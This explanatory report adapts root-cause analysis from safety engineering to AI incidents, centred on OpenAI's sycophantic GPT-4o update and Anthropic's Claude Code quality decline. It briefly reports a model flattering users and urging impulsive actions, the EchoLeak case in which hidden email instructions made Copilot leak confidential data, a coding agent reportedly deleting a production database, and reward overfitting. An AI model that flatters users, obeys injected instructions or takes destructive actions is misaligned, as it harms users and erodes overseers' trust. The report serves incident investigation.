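# Root-cause analysis of AI incidents with methods from safety engineering

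## What a root cause is, and why learned behaviour is hard to trace

Root-cause analysis is a structured inquiry into why an accident or failure happened, meant to find changes that will prevent a recurrence. Investigators have long used it in aviation, medicine and heavy industry, and AI developers now have reason to learn it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan noted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root-cause analysis after incidents, but that the EU had not yet described how to conduct one.

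Safety engineers use several methods to trace the causes of accidents and defects. The five whys, in which an investigator asks "why?" of each answer in turn, comes from the carmaker Toyota. Kaoru Ishikawa, a Japanese quality-control engineer, popularised the fishbone diagram, which sorts possible causes into branches along a spine. Both methods were developed in factories, where investigators can often trace a defect to a machine, a material or a way of working. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, devised AcciMap in the 1990s to chart causes at every level from the equipment up to the regulator and the government. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST, the newest of the four. It treats an accident as a failure of control and is part of the systems approach that *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) sets out.

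### Causes, factors and faults

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or behaved in a way that could have. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose definitions Ezell and colleagues quote, uses "incident" only for events that led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The broader definition is more useful to an investigator because the same methods work for both.

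NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) distinguishes proximate causes from root causes with the example of a blown fuse that makes the lights go out. The blown fuse is the proximate cause, the one nearest in time to the outcome, and replacing it will bring the lights back for a while. The fuse blew because of a short in a wire, which an electrician can repair. The wire shorted because nobody maintained the wiring, and the wiring went unmaintained because the maintenance budget was too small. The budget is a root cause in NASA's sense, an underlying factor that helped to create the proximate cause. If nobody corrects it, other circuits in the building may fail for the same reason.

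The fuse worked, since a fuse is meant to blow when the current is too high. A component fault is an identifiable part's departure from its specification, and here it was in the wire. Even in this small example, the proximate cause and the faulty part are different.

NASA has analysts check every candidate cause by asking whether the outcome would still have happened without it, which lawyers and philosophers call a but-for test. Without the short, the fuse would have held, so the short is a cause. Suppose the cellar was also damp, and the damp aged the insulation a little faster, but the neglected wire would have shorted that winter anyway. The damp is then a contributing factor, because it made the failure more likely but removing it alone would not have prevented it. When the evidence is incomplete, NASA lets analysts call a cause "probable" if there is more evidence for it than against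 it.

Engineers disagree about how many root causes to look for. NASA expects several in a typical case. The US Department of Energy's *Assessment And Reporting Guidance* tells the investigator to select one direct cause, up to three contributing causes, and one root cause, the one whose correction will prevent recurrence and have the widest effect. A single root cause is easy to record and act on. But the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn of "root cause seduction", in which belief in a single root cause gives people an illusion of control, and they go on fixing symptoms while the process that produced them continues. Looking for several root causes, as NASA does, suits AI better because of how developers build models.

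### How a language model gets its behaviour

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose AI systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and that developers create in several stages. One kind is the language model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. The weights are set by training rather than written by hand. Training makes an enormous number of small adjustments, each of which can change many weights at once.

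In pretraining, the first stage, the model practises predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, much of it from the web. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that datasets of this size are hard to curate, although the choice of data greatly affects what a system can do and tends to do. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any manner found in its data, including flattery.

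Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's two-step process. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to a prompt, the developers' scoring methods rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely. Each source of scores is a reward signal. Separate signals may measure whether a response is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave), and appeals to users.

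The relative weight of these signals matters as much as the signals themselves. In the simplest scheme the total reward for a response is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the score from one signal, and each w is the weight the developers give it. OpenAI's post contains no formula, but an example with invented numbers shows how changing a weight can change which answer scores higher. A user asks about a poor business idea. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal built from user approval scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the approval signal a weight of 0.5, the candid answer scores higher overall, 1.0 to 0.95. If the approval signal's weight is raised to 1, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though the primary signal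 still scores the candid answer higher and the approval signal accurately records what users like.

Users interact with a trained model through a deployment layer, which includes settings, tools, filters, monitoring, any memory of earlier conversations, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's words. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 someone modified its system prompt to direct its answer on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator can find such an instruction, delete it, and see within minutes whether the behaviour stops.

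A tendency that a model learned in training is the combined result of countless adjustments to its weights, so no single line of code can be identified as its cause. Tracing a behaviour back to the training examples that produced it is still a research problem, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes it in its agenda.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

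GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. Developers often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one updated model and evaluated it for release.

OpenAI began rolling out one such update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new model was sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a milder case in which a user asked, as a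 joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The prompt change confused some people about the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote at first that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The programmer Simon Willison compared the old and new prompts on his blog and found a suspicious instruction in the old one, to "match the user's vibe". Willison (2025) then added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap, and new instructions can suppress a behaviour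 that the old ones did not create.

In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI attributed the problem to training. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data, each of which OpenAI said "had looked beneficial individually". One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had good reason to want this signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably added to the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

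OpenAI reviewed the model in several ways before launch. Offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions run before any user sees the model, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model at length, and some of them reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to weigh these few testers' concerns against the good results, and it chose to launch. It later called the decision wrong and promised to change its process.

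The sources do not quite agree about the testers' warning. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a more explicit warning. The candidate, known internally as HH, had won the A/B tests, and users were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate the user, and three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. An investigator would want to read the messages to determine whether anyone had named the problem before launch.

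OpenAI describes the causes tentatively. It offers an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". It is even more cautious about memory, saying that it had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. An earlier, shorter OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had named only one mistake, too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports an experiment in which the company retrained the model with one of the changes left out. The public has only the informed judgement of the people who built the model, given a week or so after the event.

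Later writers have been less careful. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models mislead novices, attributes to OpenAI the view that the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was the cause. *M-CARE* (2026), which writes up AI failures as clinical case reports, states without qualification that the mechanism was "RLHF feedback loop miscalibration" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide some support for a single main cause. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That may well be right, but it is a newspaper's summary of an internal finding, with no published test behind it, so an investigator should record it as probable.

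The harm from the April update to GPT-4o is no easier to identify. Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* counts more than 20 lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm, physical harm or death, but those suits concern the use of ChatGPT generally, and the update was live for less than a week.

### How the update differs from a shorted wire

No part of the update is known to have broken its specification. The thumbs signal recorded what users liked, the A/B test fairly measured the same thing, and OpenAI reported no bug in the training code in either of its posts. An engineer who checked each part of the process against its purpose might well have passed them all. But the model as a whole departed from its specification, because the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

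Safety engineers know this pattern from other fields. Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a related method for finding hazards before an accident, counts unsafe interactions between components among the causes of accidents, even when none of the components has failed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They warn against treating a large model as a single component, since that only groups a vast array of parts, inputs and human decisions under one name. The missing sycophancy evaluation was a serious gap in the safeguards, but it was not a broken part that caused the behaviour. Running the evaluation might have stopped the launch, but the model would have been just as sycophantic.

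According to OpenAI, several small causes also acted together. Its description fits a diffuse training influence, a cause spread over many training examples, rewards or design choices, none of which is defective by itself. The but-for test handles such causes poorly, because the behaviour may persist when any one of those examples, rewards or choices is removed. If OpenAI's staff were right that the weight on liked exchanges was the main cause, the influence was still diffuse, because it came from a very large number of honest ratings, none of them an error, and from the importance that the developers gave them.

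Signals of this kind can mislead other developers too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) follows 15 successive versions of a chatbot for social conversation. At version 12, a reward model that the developers had trained on user traffic showed a win rate above 70%, but engagement fell in live tests. The developers diagnosed overfitting to the reward, meaning that training had raised the score without improving what it was meant to measure. The same version also used far too many emojis, which the developers corrected by changing their instructions to annotators and their mix of data.

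Finally, what changed was how often GPT-4o flattered people, whereas a blown fuse is a single event. The model had flattered people before April. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made it too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included the late-March version that OpenAI restored in the rollback. *M-CARE* states that the condition was absent until the update introduced it, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark. More likely, the update made an existing tendency much more common.

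A transcript in which ChatGPT praises a soggy cereal cafe is weak evidence that the update caused the flattery, because the March version might have given the same answer on some attempts. The but-for question therefore has to be how much less often the model would have flattered its users without this change. To answer it, an investigator needs to run working copies of both versions on the same prompts, enough times to tell a real difference from chance.

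## Securing the evidence and sorting the failure

Before applying the five whys, AcciMap or any other method to an AI incident, an investigator needs to preserve the evidence, reproduce the behaviour, measure how often it occurs, and sort the failure by kind. Each step depends on the one before. An investigator cannot replay a deleted conversation, and one replay reveals little because the system may answer the same question differently each time.

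Rolling back a model or editing a system prompt to stop an incident can destroy evidence, because it changes the system that failed. The company should not delay the repair, but somebody should copy the running configuration first and keep the weights of the withdrawn model.

### What to keep, and who holds it

The evidence usually lies with the developer who trained the model, the deployer who built a product on it (often the same company), and the user. The table combines the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping with those recommended in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses its words.

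| Evidence | What to keep | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier; weights of the new and previous versions | Developer; the deployer can log which version it called |
| System prompt and other deployment settings | Full text and values in force at the time, with dated changes | Deployer |
| Conversation | Everything the model received, including memory and retrieved pages, and everything it produced | Deployer; the user may have a copy |
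| Tool logs | Each call, its result, any error, and the tool's version and state | Deployer and tool provider; the user, for software on their own machine |
| Reasoning traces | The unedited text, where it exists | Developer, sometimes the deployer |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed, limits on length | Deployer |
| Training records | Data, feedback, reward signals and methods behind each version | Developer |
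| Release records | Test results, testers' comments, approvals and objections | Whoever approved the release |

Companies delete some of these records quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers sign agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. An investigator should therefore ask every holder to suspend deletion before asking anyone for copies.

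People can also alter records. Sidhu and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, which make unauthorised edits detectable. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what AI agents do, found no such guarantee established in the descriptions of the systems it reviewed. An investigator can partly compensate by computing a cryptographic hash of each file on receipt. The hash is a short fingerprint that will no longer match the file if anyone later alters it, but it cannot reveal edits made before the file arrived.

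Full logs create a privacy risk. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised data, so the investigator should restrict access to the logs and record who reads them.

### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues wrote their framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The framework sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups and matches each group to the records an investigator can use to test it.

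System factors belong to the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model, its tools and the user). To examine them, an investigator needs design documents, change logs, the system prompt and the scaffolding's logs. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as a vague or contradictory task, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page containing hidden commands. To examine these, the investigator needs the user's prompt, the outside material the agent read, and the tool records.

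Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled its task. Ezell and colleagues sort them into four stages (observation, understanding, decision-making and action) without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does. For example, a coding agent fails at observation if it overlooks an existing piece of code, and at understanding if it finds the code but misjudges its purpose. The evidence for these errors is the reasoning trace and the record of what the agent wrote and did.

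The framework lists user prompts and outside material as evidence for contextual factors only, which seems too narrow. Without the page that contained a warning, an investigator can hardly show that an agent overlooked it. Reasoning traces also need care because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, they don't always faithfully describe how a model reached its answer.

They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in a malicious email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered out the instructions nor blocked the output, and the contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own request, or it may have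 recognised them as foreign and complied anyway. The two errors would need different repairs, and the public advisories do not contain the logs and reasoning traces that could distinguish them.

Ezell and colleagues discuss the GPT-4o update under system factors. This grouping has a drawback for such incidents because it puts the system prompt, which a developer can edit in a minute, together with the training data. Investigators need experiments to separate the effects of the deployment layer from those of the trained model.

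### Reproducing the behaviour and measuring its rate

To reproduce a behaviour, the investigator gives the same model version the same complete input under the same settings many times. Tools should run in a sealed copy of the environment or return recorded results. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025. Replaying that incident with access to a live database could cause the same damage again.

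If the behaviour does not appear, the copy may lack something the original had, such as the user's stored memory or a test feature the company had enabled for some accounts. The behaviour may also be rare. A failure with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs (0.99^100).

Public records can't be used to calculate the failure rate. The registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled holds 487 records of incidents and demonstrated vulnerabilities, including 92 failures that no attacker triggered. It can show an investigator that a kind of failure has happened before. But nobody knows how many uses of agents produced those records, so, as Kumar and colleagues stress, the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or causal effects. To estimate the rate, the investigator has to choose a set of prompts that resembles real use, fix a rule for what counts as a failure,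 and count the failures.

Whoever does the counting should not know which version produced which answer. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for food delivery whose conversations are inspected around the clock by an outside AI model. The inspecting model receives the dialogue, the tool results and the policy in force. It does not receive the identity of the agent's model or any earlier quality score, because it could then judge by that information instead of by the agent's behaviour.

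The number of runs depends on how small a difference the investigator wants to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two failure rates. The usual approximation for the runs needed in each arm of the comparison, that is, for each version, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. Detecting a doubling in the rate takes more runs when the behaviour is rarer. To tell 1% from 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs per arm. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 per arm, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

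The formula assumes independent runs. If the investigator draws 2,300 runs from ten prompts, the result mostly describes those ten prompts. In *When Agents Fail*, a large comparison of AI agents, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each task four times. To account for this repetition, they calculated margins of error by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, instead of single runs.

Plain repetition becomes impractical for very rare failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, propose pausing partly written answers at intervals and devoting more of the remaining runs to those that seem likely to end in the failure. Weights then correct the estimate for this uneven sampling. Their method uses the model's internal signals to choose which answers to continue, so an outside investigator who can only send prompts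 and read replies cannot use it.

### Sorting the failure

An investigator should check the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming the model or its deployment. An error in either can look like a model failure, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling them out first. Jiang and colleagues discard a verdict when the inspection was at fault, and they don't give a conversation a quality label if a timeout or a missing file spoiled it.

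The remaining failures fall into four kinds. The first is a component fault, such as a software bug. The second is a configuration choice, where a setting someone picked works as intended but has a bad result. The third is learned behaviour, where the model misbehaves even though its instructions, tools and information are all in order. The fourth is a mixture of these, where the failure rate depends on the combination.

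Developers often sort failures by who must make the repair. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), a study of a financial research agent, assigns each failure to the people responsible for the agent's instructions, tools, data or model. The model category holds the remaining failures, which only a different model would fix. A failure belongs there only if no instruction was missing or wrong and the model already had the facts it needed at the decisive step. Both conditions are worth checking in any investigation. But a leftover category also includes every failure whose real cause the investigator missed, so a finding of "learned behaviour" needs its own evidence.

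Jiang and colleagues look for such evidence by replaying a failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. They do not blame an instruction just because it changed around the time of the failure. When the replays cannot isolate a cause, they keep the label "multi-cause or unknown". If a tool returned wrong data and the model then made a mistake, they send the case to the tool's engineers, since the model was working from a corrupted state. That rule suits their purpose of choosing training examples, but an incident investigator should record both errors, because a better model might have noticed that the data were wrong.

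### The swap test

A release often changes the model and its deployment layer together. The swap test separates their effects by running the old and new model in both the old and new deployment, on the same prompts. Suppose the failure is endorsing a plainly bad plan, and the four combinations give these invented rates:

| Invented failure rates | Old deployment | New deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 6% |
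| New model | 12% | 22% |

The rate rose by 18 percentage points from the old release to the new one (4% to 22%). Changing only the model adds 8 points (4% to 12%), and changing only the deployment adds 2 (4% to 6%). Together those make 10, so the other 8 points appear only when the new model runs in the new deployment. Statisticians call these 8 points an interaction and calculate them as 22 − 12 − 6 + 4 = 8.

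The interaction changes the result of a but-for test. Restoring the old model would remove 16 points, and restoring the old deployment would remove 10. These add up to more than the total rise because either repair eliminates the shared 8 points. A team that tested only the prompt change would find that reversing it cut failures nearly in half, but the model would still fail three times as often as its predecessor.

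Interactions also take more runs to establish than simple differences, because the estimate combines the errors in all four rates. With 1,000 independent runs per combination, the 95% margin on those 8 points is about 4 points either way. With 100 runs it is about 12, and the investigator could not rule out that there was no interaction. The size of an interaction also depends on whether one expects the effects to add or multiply. If they multiply, the new deployment should raise the new model's rate by half, from 12% to 18%, as it raised the old model's rate by half, and the unexplained excess is only 4 points.

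Zhang and colleagues used the same crossed design to compare agents, running four models in four harnesses on matched tasks. A harness is the program that runs a model as an agent, and it is part of the deployment layer. They found that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of the models. On 45 software-repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 36% and MiniMax M3 solved 31% in the Codex CLI harness. In the OpenCode harness, DeepSeek solved 32% and MiniMax solved 63%.

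The model may still matter more than the harness on average. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, pass rates varied by 16.8 percentage points across models in one harness, but by 4.9 to 7.2 points across harnesses with the model held fixed. The comparison somewhat favours a larger spread across models, because it covered twelve models but only three to five harnesses, and the gap between best and worst tends to widen with more candidates.

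An investigator should count failures by type as well as in total. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested a GLM model in two harnesses. In one, its main failure was acting too early, in 66% of cases. In the other, it acted too early in only 29% of cases but failed to act at all in another 37%, so the overall failure rate barely changed. A swap test that recorded only success or failure would have missed the harness's effect.

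For the GPT-4o update, an investigator would run the March and April versions of the model with each of the system prompts from before and after OpenAI's emergency edit. This test can point to a layer of the system, but a new deployment may contain a dozen changes, which the investigator then has to reverse one at a time. If the new model is responsible, finding out which part of its training caused the failure requires retraining experiments. The test also requires the developer to still have the old model in working order.

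### A vague decline with three separate causes

Users of GPT-4o saw one obvious change in behaviour, which OpenAI traced to several training influences acting together. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained instead of a broad, inconsistent decline. It looked like a worse model, but three separate product changes had caused it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, gives the dates and mechanisms.

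On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it the wrong trade-off. The setting had worked as intended, so the failure is classed as a configuration choice.

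The second change, on 26 March, was a component fault. Anthropic meant to save users money by clearing the model's old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, but a bug kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued to work but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made usage limits run out faster, because requests with missing reasoning could not use the cached text that makes repeated requests cheaper. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

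The third change came on 16 April with the release of Claude Opus 4.7. The model tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. This case comes closest to a mixture of causes, because Anthropic chose the instruction to counter a learned tendency, and it did harm in combination with other prompt changes.

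A drop of 3% is easy to miss. Anthropic doesn't give the baseline or the number of runs, but if a score fell from 80% to 77%, then by the formula above, detecting the drop reliably would take about 2,900 runs per arm.

The first two changes overlapped for twelve days, and the third began six days after the second ended. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so complaints varied with when and how people used the product. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first could not tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

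The idle-session bug was especially hard to catch. It had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and it appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to find. One was a change to message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which incidentally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. A swap test of short, fresh conversations would also have missed the bug, so the "new deployment" in such a test has to include long sessions, pauses and whatever else real users do.

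Users held some of the best evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. This fits the causes Anthropic identified, though Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit. User reports matter for other services too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

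InfoQ also treats one user's workaround that improved the output as validation of the diagnosis about the word limit. This is weaker evidence than removing single lines, because the workaround countered five suspected problems at once.

Anthropic had a similar incident in August and early September 2025, when users reported erratic answers from several Claude models. Three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models caused the problem. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another was a misconfiguration that corrupted output on some servers, and the third was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, and Anthropic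 said the resulting mix of reports did not point to any single cause. All three were component faults, whereas only one of the 2026 causes was.

The 2025 investigation also shows why a first sorting should stay open to revision. On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs, already fixed, that had affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic was still monitoring complaints about Claude Opus 4.1, which was not listed under either bug. Its fuller account the following week listed three bugs, including the server misconfiguration, which had affected Opus 4.1.

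## The five whys

The five whys is the simplest of the methods. An investigator writes down the problem and keeps asking "why?" until reaching a cause that somebody can correct. Most accounts credit it to Toyota's founder, Sakichi Toyoda, or to Taiichi Ohno, the architect of the company's production system. But in the TWI Institute's *The Secrets of Isao Kato* (2020), Isao Kato, a Toyota trainer who worked under Ohno, recalls going to Ohno's office and proposing that they ask why five times.

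### Ohno's stopped machine

The standard example comes from Ohno's book on the production system, and the Lean Enterprise Institute's *5 Whys* reproduces it. In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. Why did the machine stop? An overload blew the fuse.
2. Why was there an overload? The bearing had too little lubricant.
3. Why did it have too little? The lubrication pump was not pumping enough.
4. Why not? The pump's shaft was worn and rattling.
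5. Why was the shaft worn? The pump had no strainer, so metal scrap got in.

Ohno managed a machine shop where breakdowns recurred because workers fixed only the nearest cause. Replacing the fuse would have restarted the machine, but scrap would have kept wearing out the pump. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Clarifying the '5 Whys' Problem-Solving Method* adds a check: read the finished chain from the bottom up with "therefore" between the steps. There was no strainer, therefore scrap got in, therefore the shaft wore out, and so on up to the stopped machine.

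A written five-whys chain leaves out most of the investigation behind it. The Lean Thinker's *Not Just Asking Why?* (2008) treats each "why?" as a separate investigation. A technician has to rule out a dead power feed, a broken connection and a bad fuse before blaming an overload, and check whether oil is reaching the bearing before blaming lubrication. Teruyuki Minoura, a Toyota executive who had worked under Ohno, complained that poorly trained people skip these checks and simply deduce five causes. *Teruyuki Minoura (Toyota Exec) Talks About Problems with 5-Whys* (Paradies, 2007) preserves his remark from a page that Toyota later removed.

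### Two chains for one incident

The table applies the method twice to the GPT-4o update. Both chains are illustrations based on OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, and OpenAI did not publish either of them. Both start from the problem that ChatGPT suddenly flattered its users much more than before.

| Why? | Release chain | Reward chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI had launched a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o. | The new version had learned in training to give more agreeable answers. |
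| 2 | Why launch it? The test results looked good, and OpenAI trusted them over some testers' unease. | Why had it learned that? The rewards in training favoured agreeable answers more than before. |
| 3 | Why trust the results over the testers? The testers had only an impression, with no measurement behind it. | Why did they? The primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, had lost influence. |
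| 4 | Why was there no measurement? No sycophancy test was in the release checks. | Why had it lost influence? OpenAI had added a reward for user approval. |

Every answer is true, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. The release chain follows OpenAI's description of its own decisions. In the reward chain, the new signal is known to have existed, while the loss of influence is what OpenAI believes happened. Both chains pass the "therefore" check.

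The release chain leads to one repair, a sycophancy test before each launch, and the reward chain leads to another, giving users' ratings less weight. The test would leave the training process unchanged, and reducing the weight of ratings would leave OpenAI with no way to measure sycophancy from other causes. The process improvements in OpenAI's account concern testing, approval and communication, so they mostly fit the release chain.

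The method gives an investigator no basis for choosing between the two chains. Its goal is to find a cause whose removal will prevent a recurrence, and both final answers could plausibly be one. The chains first differed at the first "why?", where one answer was about a decision and the other about training.

Hospitals have the same difficulty. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) gives three credible chains for a single error, in which a patient received another patient's medicine. The chains end at a badly designed wristband printer, a hospital that did not consider such printers critical to safety, and a culture of "just get the job done". A tree diagram of the same error contains 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so a single root cause covers under 3% of the possible targets for action. That percentage gives trivial and decisive factors equal weight,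 but the three chains alone show that the result depends on who asks the questions.

Card also objects to the assumption that the deepest cause is the best place to intervene. If nurses could not give a drug without first checking the wristband, most of the deeper causes would no longer matter for preventing this error.

### Where a chain fails on learned behaviour

An investigator can list all the changes OpenAI suspected in one answer, but the next "why?" has to be about one of them, so the chain leaves out the others.

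Ballé (2012) defends this narrowing in *The Five Whys*. He accepts that most technical problems have several causes, so he recommends listing the candidates and testing them one by one before asking the first "why?", then pursuing the factor with the largest impact. Art Smalley, solving a first problem in Ohno's engine plant, tested more than ten factors before finding that bacteria had contaminated the lubricating liquid. This method works when one factor causes most of the harm by itself. If the sycophancy in GPT-4o came mainly from the combination of changes, testing each change alone could have found no problem with any of them.

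The answers also depend on what the participants know. Ballé points out that someone less familiar with Ohno's machine could have answered differently and reached another conclusion. At an AI company, people who manage launches will tend to produce something like the release chain, while people who train models will tend to produce something like the reward chain. Toyota's remedy for guesswork is to go and look, and a technician who opens the pump can see the metal scrap. Engineers can't find the cause of a model's behavior just by looking at its billions of weights, so they have to run experiments.

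An investigator needs a stated rule for when to stop, and a fixed number of questions doesn't provide one either. In Lean Blog's *Even Ohno's Classic "5 Whys" Example Deserves Another Why* (2026), Mark Graban counts seven whys in Ohno's example, because the first and last answers each contain two steps. One of Card's chains has six. Graban also thinks Ohno stopped too early, because nobody asked why the strainer was missing. In another version of the story, Graban keeps asking and learns that a worker had taken the part to repair a different robot, because the stockroom had reordered too late and run out. The release chain can also go further. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of its deployment process.

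### "Why did the model do that?"

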